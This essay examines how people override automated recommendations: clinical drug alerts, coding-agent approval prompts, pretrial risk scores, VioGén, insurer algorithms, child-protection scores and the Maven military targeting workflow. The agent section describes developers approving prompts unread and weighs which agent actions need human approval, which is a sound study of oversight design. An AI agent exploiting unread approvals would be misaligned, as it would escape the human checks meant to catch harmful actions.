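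Real acceptance rates are consistent with this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their interaction alerts to keep unimportant ones to a minimum. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, compared with 9% at the ten organisations that Wright and colleagues studied. The screening may not explain the whole difference, because the practices and years also differed.

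Among the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, 68.2% of sampled overrides were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

### Two accounts of alert fatigue

Doctors and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two processes. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to sort. The other is learned disregard, in which people see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop responding, even when they have time to read them. If the problem is overload, a hospital should reduce the number of alerts or simplify the work around them. If people have learned to disregard an alert, retiring it or changing how it looks may help.

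In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both accounts using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

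Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But with each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30%. If a clinician who got three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, we would expect a similar clinician who got four to accept about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The patterns for drug alerts were less clear, because clinicians accepted so few that the rate could hardly fall further.

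To test whether clinicians become desensitised to alerts, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often they accepted six new reminders, starting from the month the reminders first appeared. Acceptance did not start high and then decline, as it should have if clinicians had been getting used to them. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

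Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results support overload, but the results don't rule out learned disregard. They counted repeated alerts as a form of overload, yet they explain that false alarms teach people, consciously or not, that an alarm is unreliable, so the effect of repetition could come from either process. The clinicians' organisation had used the same record system since 2003. If the clinicians had already learned to ignore reminders in general, the acceptance rate for a new one would have started low and had little room to fall.

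Declining reminders could also cause the repeats, because a vaccine reminder that a clinician declines may appear again at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who decline more would then see more repeats, even if repetition had no influence on them. A hospital could test whether repetition has an effect by suppressing repeats for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and comparing how both halves respond to first-time reminders.

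### What override logs contain

Wright and colleagues list four purposes for which hospitals collect override reasons: to have a record, in case of a lawsuit, that the doctor knew about the risk; to explain the decision to the pharmacist, who then doesn't have to call; to make the doctor think twice; and to find alerts that need repair. A reason that serves one purpose may not serve another. "Will monitor" may help a doctor in court, but the people who maintain the software can't tell from it whether the alert was wrong.

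Two of the ten organisations required a reason for every override. Prescribers there overrode 93% of alerts, compared with 90% at the other eight. The organisations differed in many other ways, but these figures are no evidence that the requirement made prescribers more likely to follow the advice. Where reasons were optional, prescribers gave them for 8% to 82% of overrides.

The logs contained about two million reasons, which Wright and colleagues sorted into categories.

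| Reason chosen | Share of logged reasons | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Whether anyone did |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | Whether the prescriber was right |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | What the benefit was |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | Whether it is still safe |
| Dose adjusted | 5% | Whether the new dose was low enough |
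| Nothing to do with interactions | 4% | The real reason |
| Everything else | 7% | |

These shares are less representative of American doctors in general than the large numbers make them seem, because one organisation supplied two-thirds of all the reasons. The menus also varied. One had three options and another had a hundred, and only five of the ten included any version of "will monitor", the most popular answer.

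The most common reason prescribers give for overriding an alert is that they "will monitor" the patient, but they usually have to order the blood test separately and may forget. Only one organisation let them order such precautions from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. In about 12,000 other overrides, the prescriber chose an answer such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug". The software counted these as rejections, although the prescriber intended to avoid the interaction.

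About 85,000 of the reasons made no sense for an interaction alert, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". They were on the menu because many organisations used one list for every type of medication alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that people often pick the first item, or any item, to get back to their work. This is a guess, because they had no data on the order of the menus, but the nonsensical answers show that at least some people weren't choosing carefully. Nobody can tell from the log whether a prescriber who picked "benefit outweighs risk" had actually weighed them.

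Other staff often can't see the logged reasons, and outpatient pharmacies rarely receive them. Some prescribers chose "defer to pharmacist", although the system may not have notified the pharmacist. Each could then assume that the other was dealing with the risk.

Doctors give different reasons for overriding alerts when they type them than when they choose from a list. Two inpatient prescribing systems used the same database of interactions, but one asked for a reason from a list and the other had a text box. Over a year, the systems issued 15,636 alerts, and the reasons from the list matched the typed ones in only 46% of cases. Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that weren't on the list, and often explained why they considered the alert inappropriate, which would help someone fix it. But the typed reasons were hard to count because doctors wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209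 different ways.

Wright and colleagues decided not to collect free-text reasons, partly because such reasons had often contained confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in their earlier work. In a simulation with 20 prescribers, a redesigned alert with a list of reasons produced more clinically appropriate answers than the older text box. This is weak evidence that the list made anyone think harder, because a ready-made reason sounds appropriate even if the prescriber doesn't believe it.

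### Sorting the reasons and repairing the rules

Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, propose a common way to classify override reasons, so that hospitals can compare their logs. ("PC CDS" stands for patient-centred clinical decision support.) They drew on 30 articles and on lists from six organisations, and arrived at six groups:

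- The advice doesn't apply to the patient.
- It arrives at the wrong time or goes to the wrong person.
- The user disagrees with the evidence.
- The user is worried about the effect on the patient's health.
- The patient doesn't want it.
- It isn't practical.

The groups are useful because they call for different fixes. If doctors keep answering "I have not yet seen the patient", the hospital can show the alert later in the visit. If they answer that the patient has already had the test elsewhere, the hospital needs better records. Boxwala and colleagues keep "Patient refuses" apart from the main groups because it doesn't show whether the obstacle was cost, fear or something else.

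The categories of override reasons were too abstract to put on a doctor's screen. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest short answers for each of the 28 subgroups, some with a blank for details. They also explain how to add the answers to standards such as HL7's CDS Hooks, and recommend testing them in several health systems first. Shared wording would make logs easier to compare, but it wouldn't stop people from picking the first item on the list.

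A hospital can sometimes tell which alerts to fix first without looking at the logged reasons. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the 38,409 alerts. Some false alarms arose because the software searched for interacting drugs over too long a period, so a patient who had stopped one drug before starting the other could still set off the alert. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the overrides were harmless. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.

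In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee organised a larger clean-up called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists volunteered to review alerts. For each alert, they looked at how it worked, how often it appeared and how often people accepted it. They were also encouraged to read the comments people left when overriding it, ask its most frequent recipients what they thought of it, and check the medical evidence. They then recommended keeping, changing or removing the alert.

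To help volunteers choose, the organisers gave each group of alerts a burden score. The score was the number of times the alerts appeared in any form plus ten times the number of overridden pop-ups. Flu vaccine alerts scored 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550, the eleventh highest of 141 groups. Volunteers could win prizes for their effect on the system, which might have tempted them to remove useful warnings, but the organisers or a clinical committee had to approve the changes.

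The volunteers reviewed 84 of the 419 alerts. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the hospital turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. The total number of alerts fell by about 15%, or 71,227 a week. The hospital's announcement describes all of these as interruptive, but only about 43,000 alerts a week were interruptive before the programme began, so at least 28,000 of those removed must have been non-interruptive. McCoy and colleagues counted alerts before and after the programme, but we can't tell from those counts whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts or whether patients were safer.

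A high override rate is a good reason to review an alert, but the alert may still be worth keeping. Suppose a duplicate-drug alert and a kidney alert each appear 1,000 times, and doctors override each one 900 times. If the shares of appropriate overrides match those in the three-year inpatient study, doctors are wrong to override 18 of the duplicate-drug alerts and 880 of the kidney alerts. The hospital could remove the duplicate-drug alert at little risk. The kidney alert needs a better design, perhaps one that shows the patient's kidney results and offers a safer dose in one click.

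The logged override rate may also be too low, which makes alerts look more effective than they are. Park and colleagues' sample included 182 alerts logged as accepted because the doctor had removed or changed the order. The records showed that in at least 155 of these, the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

### Approval prompts in software agents

Many software agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision, ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Like drug alerts, these approval prompts interrupt people, can appear many times a day and usually concern something harmless. A doctor who clicks past alerts without reading them will reject good advice and go ahead with their own order, whereas a developer who clicks "Approve" without reading will let the agent carry out bad actions.

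Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. They didn't measure how often people approved prompts, but the interviews help explain why declining can be more work than accepting. One developer said that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another said that after asking an agent to fix its code, you have to review the code again because the agent may have changed other parts.

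The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was partly because developers had divided the work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards and were more thorough when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save time, developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

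Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are, especially since 12 of the developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. All the developers regularly used agents, and most had years of programming experience. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect supervision to be harder for less experienced people.

Under the model, asking less often could help more than adding a confirmation step. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times, and 20 of the requests involve something risky, such as deleting data. Two of those 20 would do harm, at a loss of 100 each, and checking a request takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5. If the developer has to consider all 200, a check prevents an average loss of only 1, so it isn't worth doing. If the agent can take the 180 routine actions without asking, each check of the remaining 20 prevents an average loss of 10. Checking is then worthwhile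 even if declining a request adds a loss of 40 compared with approving it, because a check still saves an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is more than 5.

This works only if the harmful actions are among the 20. If the software wrongly treats a harmful action as routine, the developer never gets a chance to stop it. For the worst actions, a block may be safer than a prompt. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a list of files the agent must never delete, which protects them even when nobody is paying attention.

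A company could use its approval log to decide which prompts to remove, as Vanderbilt did with its alerts. But if developers approve a type of command 999 times out of 1,000, the command may be safe, or the developers may have stopped reading the prompts. The company would need to examine a sample of the approved commands to find out, just as clinicians had to read patients' records to learn which overrides were right.

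## How do courts, public agencies and insurers make it harder to depart from a score?

A software company can quickly remove an approval prompt, but judges, police officers and insurance staff usually have less say over what it takes to depart from a score, because a statute, an official protocol or a manager's target sets the requirements. Some of these rules allow departures in only one direction. For example, a police force may let its officers raise a risk level but not lower it.

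### Kentucky: a few words on the telephone

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and telephones a judge. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. In 2011 the score came from a checklist, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. Officers told judges whether the risk of missing court or being rearrested was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points.

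In June 2011, a new Kentucky law made release without payment the presumptive outcome for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011), a court "shall" release a low-risk defendant on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

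The 2011 section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes refers to a defendant's risk without mentioning a score, so a judge who thought a low-scoring defendant was likely to flee could decide that the defendant wasn't low risk. A later version of the statutes requires judges to consider the risk assessment.

The duty to write down reasons was also narrow. Defendants who couldn't pay their bail earned a $100 credit towards it for each day in jail, and a judge who refused to release someone under that rule had to explain why in a written order. The section did not require a written order from a judge who set money bail for a low-risk defendant. In practice, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone.

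The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge overrode the presumption about two-thirds of the time, releasing only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share of these defendants released before trial, including those who paid bail, rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges for ignoring them.

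Albright found that the recommendation changed many decisions. Pretrial officers had given judges the same risk levels before June 2011, so the reform added a recommendation but no new information about the defendant. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom no recommendation applied, in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about half. A separate comparison of defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off found a similar relative increase.

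So recommendations could strongly influence judges even when judges overrode them more often than not. The small rise in total releases is consistent with this, since many defendants who no longer had to pay for release might otherwise have found the money.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. But judges who wanted money bail also now had to give a reason, and although a two-word reason takes almost no effort, it may have been enough to change a decision made in only a few minutes. Judges may also have taken the law as a sign that lawmakers wanted more people released. All of this changed on the same day, so the study can't separate the effects.

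The recommendation was easy to override, which left room for unequal treatment. Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants. Albright traces this mainly to differences between judges, since those who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The Intercept describes research in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson, who conducted the first study of the reform, told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

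The difference affects whether required reasons would help. If individual judges treat similar defendants differently, a reviewer could compare the reasons they give for each. If the gap lies mostly between courts, each judge may be applying a consistent standard, in which case their reasons would look even-handed. A reason as brief as "flight risk" would be of little use in either case. A later bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed a stricter procedure for certain drug charges. To refuse release, a judge would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was a flight risk or a danger to others, and would have to write an order with reasons specific to that defendant.

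### Spain: a score that officers can raise

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers complete a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk that the man will attack her again. Until a reform in 2025, it assigned one of five risk levels, from "not observed" to "extreme". Each level comes with its own set of protection measures.

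AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can increase the score by hand if they think the woman is in more danger than it suggests. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, writes more broadly that officers can adapt the assessment. If they can only raise it, the calculated level is a minimum, even when an officer thinks it is too high.

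There is a sensible argument for such a rule, since wasting an officer's evening on an unnecessary patrol is less serious than omitting one that might have saved a woman's life. But police time is limited, so a patrol outside one house is a patrol that another woman doesn't get. A rule that prevents officers from correcting overestimates therefore also has victims, who are harder to identify because nobody can say which woman would have had the patrol.

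Officers are usually said to keep the level VioGén assigns in 95% of cases. This figure appears in AlgorithmWatch's work, in Sanz Gallardo, who credits Eticas, and in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which was done without access to the code or case data. All three trace back to the same 2014 study, so the figure has much less support than its frequent appearance suggests, and it is more than a decade older than the system now in use. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone. This is a different claim, because a 95% rate across cases could mean that every officer changes one level in twenty, or that a few change many and the rest change none.

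If officers can only raise the level, the 95% also includes some levels they would have lowered. Suppose they assess 1,000 women and think the level is too low for 50 and too high for 100. They raise the first 50 but cannot lower the other 100. The log then shows that 95% of levels stayed as calculated, although the officers disagreed with 15% of all the levels.

Even raising a level, which requires nobody's permission, may be a burden. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that women at higher levels get more protection, including regular patrols past their homes. An officer who raises a level therefore creates work for a police force that may already be understaffed. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the system when their workload grows. In the threshold model, the patrols would add to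 the cost gap g, though they don't appear on any form.

Officers have good reason to look hard at low scores. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis of 247 women who were killed after a police assessment, 55 of whom had a "low" or "negligible" risk level. That figure doesn't give the system's error rate, which would require knowing how many other women had the same levels and came to no harm. It also doesn't show how many of the 55 levels an attentive officer would have raised. The Spanish government could help answer both questions, but according to The Star, the government has released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

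The 2025 reform, called VioGén 2, removed the "no risk" category, introduced personal protection plans and required officers to collect information about the woman's circumstances that a questionnaire may miss. Officers must do this extra interviewing whether or not they agree with the software, so unlike a form required only when they depart from the calculated level, it gives them no reason to prefer that level. Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform will restore some of the officers' judgement, but gives no figures for how often they have changed a level since.

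### Insurers: batches and targets

Two investigations in 2023 described American health insurers whose staff could depart from the software on paper but had practical reasons not to.

The ProPublica and Capitol Forum investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) examined a Cigna system called PxDx. The system compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. It sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

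A Cigna doctor could agree to a whole batch of denials with one click, but disagreeing with a single denial would presumably have meant opening the patient's file. Two minutes on one file is as long as the doctors spent on 100 average denials. This extra work was enough to discourage disagreement without a required form or password.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still face a bill. The timing is strong evidence that doctors weren't reading the files, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's list of accepted procedures was accurate, most of the denials could have been correct.

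UnitedHealth reportedly set a target for how closely staff had to follow an algorithm's predictions. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation by the health news site STAT, describes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation an older patient will need after leaving hospital. Managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, first told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction and later tightened this to 1%, which is about five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who strayed too far from the prediction risked being disciplined or fired.

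A target like this can discourage departures even if the software has no override form. If it applies to an employee's average, an extra week for one frail patient has to be offset by a shorter stay for someone else, much as each override in the *Budgeting Discretion* model uses up part of a limited stock. UnitedHealth replied that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. It said that staff use the prediction as a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be accurate, since a prediction can be only a guide in the written policy but closer to a limit in an employee's performance review.

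Patients have sued both companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to proceed: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The next month, a federal judge in California allowed part of a case against Cigna to proceed. Neither judge decided whether the patients' allegations were true.

### The case for making departures costly

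The insurers' practices are unattractive partly because the easier answer also saved the company money. A public agency may have better motives. Eticas, which is critical of VioGén, explains the appeal of scoring by contrasting it with a professional's unaided judgement, which can take account of unusual circumstances but depends heavily on that person's training, preferences and biases. Two defendants with the same record and charge might go home or stay in jail depending on which judge picks up the phone. A uniform score does little to prevent this if judges can override it for any reason or none, as Kentucky found.

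There is also evidence that many overrides make decisions worse. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) cites several studies in which people did worse by overriding algorithms.

Another argument for requiring judges to explain overrides is that a recommendation can reflect a policy the legislature chose. Before the Kentucky reform, judges released about 32% of all defendants without money bail. The new system recommended this for about 90%. According to Albright, lawmakers could have kept the old rate with the same algorithm by setting the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. The legislature had made a political choice to jail fewer people before trial. A judge who overrode the recommendation in two-thirds of cases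 was therefore departing from that policy as well as correcting a prediction, so requiring a proper explanation seems reasonable.

Evidence that a score predicts well is not a reason to make every recommendation based on it hard to refuse. A score can rank defendants correctly by risk, but the ranking does not determine where the line between release and bail should fall. If Kentucky had set the cut-off at 2 points, the research supporting the algorithm would have been equally good, but the recommendation would have pushed judges towards jailing more people.

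Written reasons can at least create a record for outsiders to review, but the record helps only if somebody reads it. According to The Intercept, nobody was checking these records in Kentucky.

### What child-protection workers did with their discretion

Consistency also does harm when the score is wrong, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provides rare evidence of what experienced staff do when a score is wrong. Its software scores reports of child abuse and neglect from 1 to 20, and workers decide which families to investigate. Workers had to investigate the highest-risk reports unless a supervisor approved an exception.

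For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

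They could do this because they had other information, such as what the caller had said and the family's records. The result shows that people can act on well-founded doubts even when they need a supervisor's approval. But the requirement may still have done harm, because some workers may have had a doubt and decided it wasn't worth raising. Finding out how many did so would require comparing them with similar workers who were free to decide alone.

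Asking a supervisor, unlike filling in a text box, means that a second person looks at the case. The supervisor may know something the worker doesn't, or may ask a question that changes the worker's mind. But if workers ask only when they want to depart from the score, no one checks a mistaken decision to follow it. A text box that opens only for departures has the same problem.

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in another county, where workers were completely free to ignore it. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and sent an investigator to about 30% of families. For a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams looked it up in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

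When teams had access to the score, the children in their cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Judging by their meeting notes, the score led them to spend more of the discussion on things it didn't cover, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed. The benefits were mostly in the more complicated cases.

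The family with the highest score may not need a visit most urgently. Suppose one family has a long record and a score of 19, and social workers already see them every week, while another has a score of 8 and a violent man has just moved in. The child in the first family may well be at greater risk of entering foster care, but an investigation could still do more good for the child in the second. A rule that makes it hard to pass over anyone scoring above 15 would send the investigator to the first family instead.

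Grimon and Mills estimate that a mandatory threshold would probably have led to more harm to children and less fairness between groups than the workers' own choices did. The evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that injuries fell, because it comes from a simulation and depends on the assumptions used. The trial randomised access to the score but did not restrict workers' discretion, since letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

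Gaps in harm between children of different races, ethnicities, sexes and incomes roughly halved when teams had the score, but none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The evidence is firmer that teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. This corrected the workers' earlier pattern with no detectable increase in harm. For Hispanic and low-income children, the simulations suggest that workers corrected the algorithm, which would have led to more investigations of those families if it had decided alone.

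The experiment is good evidence that an agency doesn't have to force people to follow a score to benefit from it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen elsewhere, because these workers had information that the score lacked, knew what went into it, and had to discuss every family with several colleagues whichever way they decided. A Kentucky judge on a short phone call had no such colleagues and much less time, and might need more pressure to follow the score.

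### What a low departure rate can mean

An agency that requires a form or a supervisor's signature to depart from a score will probably make departures rare, and may take their rarity as proof that the score is good. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 scores and change 50 that were wrong and none that were right.

| | Wrong scores | Wrong scores staff notice | Scores staff change | Noticed but left alone |
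|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Deterrence | 250 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The score is right 95% of the time in the first office, and staff correct every mistake. It is wrong 25% of the time in the second, where staff notice most of the mistakes but usually decide that correcting them isn't worth the paperwork. All three offices report that staff kept 95% of scores. Spanish police kept the same share of VioGén scores, but that percentage alone doesn't show which office they resemble.

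The third office is perhaps the easiest to misjudge. Its score is right 92% of the time, but its staff let 30 known mistakes through for every 50 they correct, so a manager who defends the software and a critic who blames the form both have a point. Without the form, staff might correct those 30 as well, but they would also override the score in some cases where the form had rightly stopped them. Whether the office would gain depends on how many of these wrong overrides there were and how much harm each one did.

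## What does accepting or declining involve in military targeting software?

The managers of those three offices could at least count how many scores their staff had changed, but outsiders have no such count for the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find possible targets and plan strikes on them. The data company Palantir built it for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Demonstrations and interviews show fairly well how users accept a target, but give few details of how they decline one.

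### From a yellow box to a strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main steps. The software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. When it detects a possible target, it draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for reviewing and confirming the software's labels.

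A user can then nominate the target, or put it forward as a candidate for a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how little effort this takes at a Palantir conference in March 2026, describing it as "left click, right click, left click" (*Multi-Domain AI*). The clicks place the target on a digital board with columns for different stages of the process. Some targets are deliberate, meaning planners chose them in advance, and others are dynamic, meaning they are moving or have only just appeared.

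Next, the software proposes a course of action. It ranks the aircraft, vehicles and other weapons that could attack the target, using criteria such as fuel, distance and how soon each could strike. The user compares them, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through surveillance feeds.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a possible target | Reviews and confirms the label |
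| Nomination | Adds the target to the board | Puts it forward with a few clicks |
| Course of action | Ranks the available weapons | Compares them and picks one |
| Approval | Carries the request to the chain of command | Approves the strike |
| Strike | Connects decision-makers with the firing unit | Orders the strike and fires |
| Assessment | Displays and stores information about the result | Judges the damage |

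Stanley described choosing a weapon and then using it, without mentioning who approves the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the software, includes the approval step. It describes a request to strike going through the chain of command, as it would have on paper.

### Nominating a target is not authorising a strike

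Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he had little idea why the software had flagged them.

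Those clicks may only have confirmed or nominated targets, in which case a commander could still have rejected them. The anecdote comes from one soldier, and we don't know how many of the targets he accepted were mistakes. The anecdote is a reason to worry about automation bias, but it isn't evidence that anyone authorised strikes without looking.

A later approval gives good protection only if the person giving it doesn't assume that somebody else has already checked. Suppose an analyst and then a commander review 100 mistaken detections. If each catches 60% of the mistakes that reach them, 16 get through. If each relies on the other and catches only 20%, 64 get through, which is more than the 40 that one careful reviewer would miss working alone.

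Some versions of the software could leave fewer steps after approval. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. According to the article, a military can automate parts of the company's platform so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

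In another example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot can still refuse, so this is a form of management by consent. But the pilot may know much less about the target than the person who approved it. If the approval is the last human decision, nobody can correct a mistake afterward.

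These are a supplier's accounts of what its product can do, so they don't establish how US forces use it. A Palantir executive told Janes that each military decides how much to automate, within the law. In *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, Bivens quotes another executive assuring the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision.

US officials give the same assurance. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". A human makes the decision whether a commander studies a target for an hour or clicks "Approve" after five seconds. The law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where a military may use AI in the process.

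### Several ways to say no

An officer who doubts a target might reject it, return it to the analyst, ask for more intelligence or wait. Someone without the authority to stop the strike might want to record their disagreement. These choices can have very different consequences. Asking for more intelligence may mean taking a drone away from another search. Waiting requires no paperwork, but a truck may drive away in the meantime, so delaying a strike on a dynamic target can amount to rejecting it.

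Asking for another look also means something different from rejecting a target. An officer who asks for one hasn't concluded that the software is wrong, just as the doctors who overrode a blood-pressure alert often planned to repeat the measurement. A log that recorded both answers as "not approved" would exaggerate how often people disagreed with the software. A log that listed only approved targets wouldn't record their doubts at all.

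An analyst who rejects a target might have to reject it again. It isn't clear from public accounts of the current Project Maven system whether a rejected vehicle can get a new yellow box the next time a drone passes. Maven's early software examined each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. Analysts in Somalia found them distracting and soon stopped using the software, as Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

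If a rejected recommendation can reappear, the analyst has to reject it every time, but can accept it with one click. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of recognising that a bus is not a military vehicle, and judges it afresh on each of five passes. The chance of rejecting it all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A screen with equally large "accept" and "reject" buttons could therefore still favour acceptance.

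Military staff work has an older way of handling disagreement. The U.S. Army's *AR 25–30* (2021), a regulation on army publications, lets senior officials concur or nonconcur with a draft that affects their responsibilities. In staff work generally, an officer can usually concur by signing, but is expected to explain a nonconcurrence in writing.

Having to explain an objection makes disagreement more work, but the explanation shows the person who wrote the draft what to change. The officer may also have days to respond, so half an hour of writing is bearable. A targeting reviewer with another 50 cases waiting would find that time much harder to spare. The staff custom applies to documents, and we can't infer from it what Maven requires of someone who rejects a target.

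### What the public doesn't know

It isn't public whether Maven requires reasons for rejecting a target, accepting one, both or neither. We also don't know whether it logs rejections as fully as acceptances, how many clicks each takes, or whether the top-ranked weapon is already selected when the list appears. Most importantly, the military hasn't published how often reviewers reject correct recommendations or how often they reject incorrect ones.

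Secrecy is reasonable here because an enemy who knew what made reviewers reject a target could disguise targets accordingly. Probasco considers it inappropriate to publish the system's details because US forces are still using it. The way people decline a target may also vary, since Maven can change its interface according to a user's role or security clearance. An analyst and a commander may therefore see different options.

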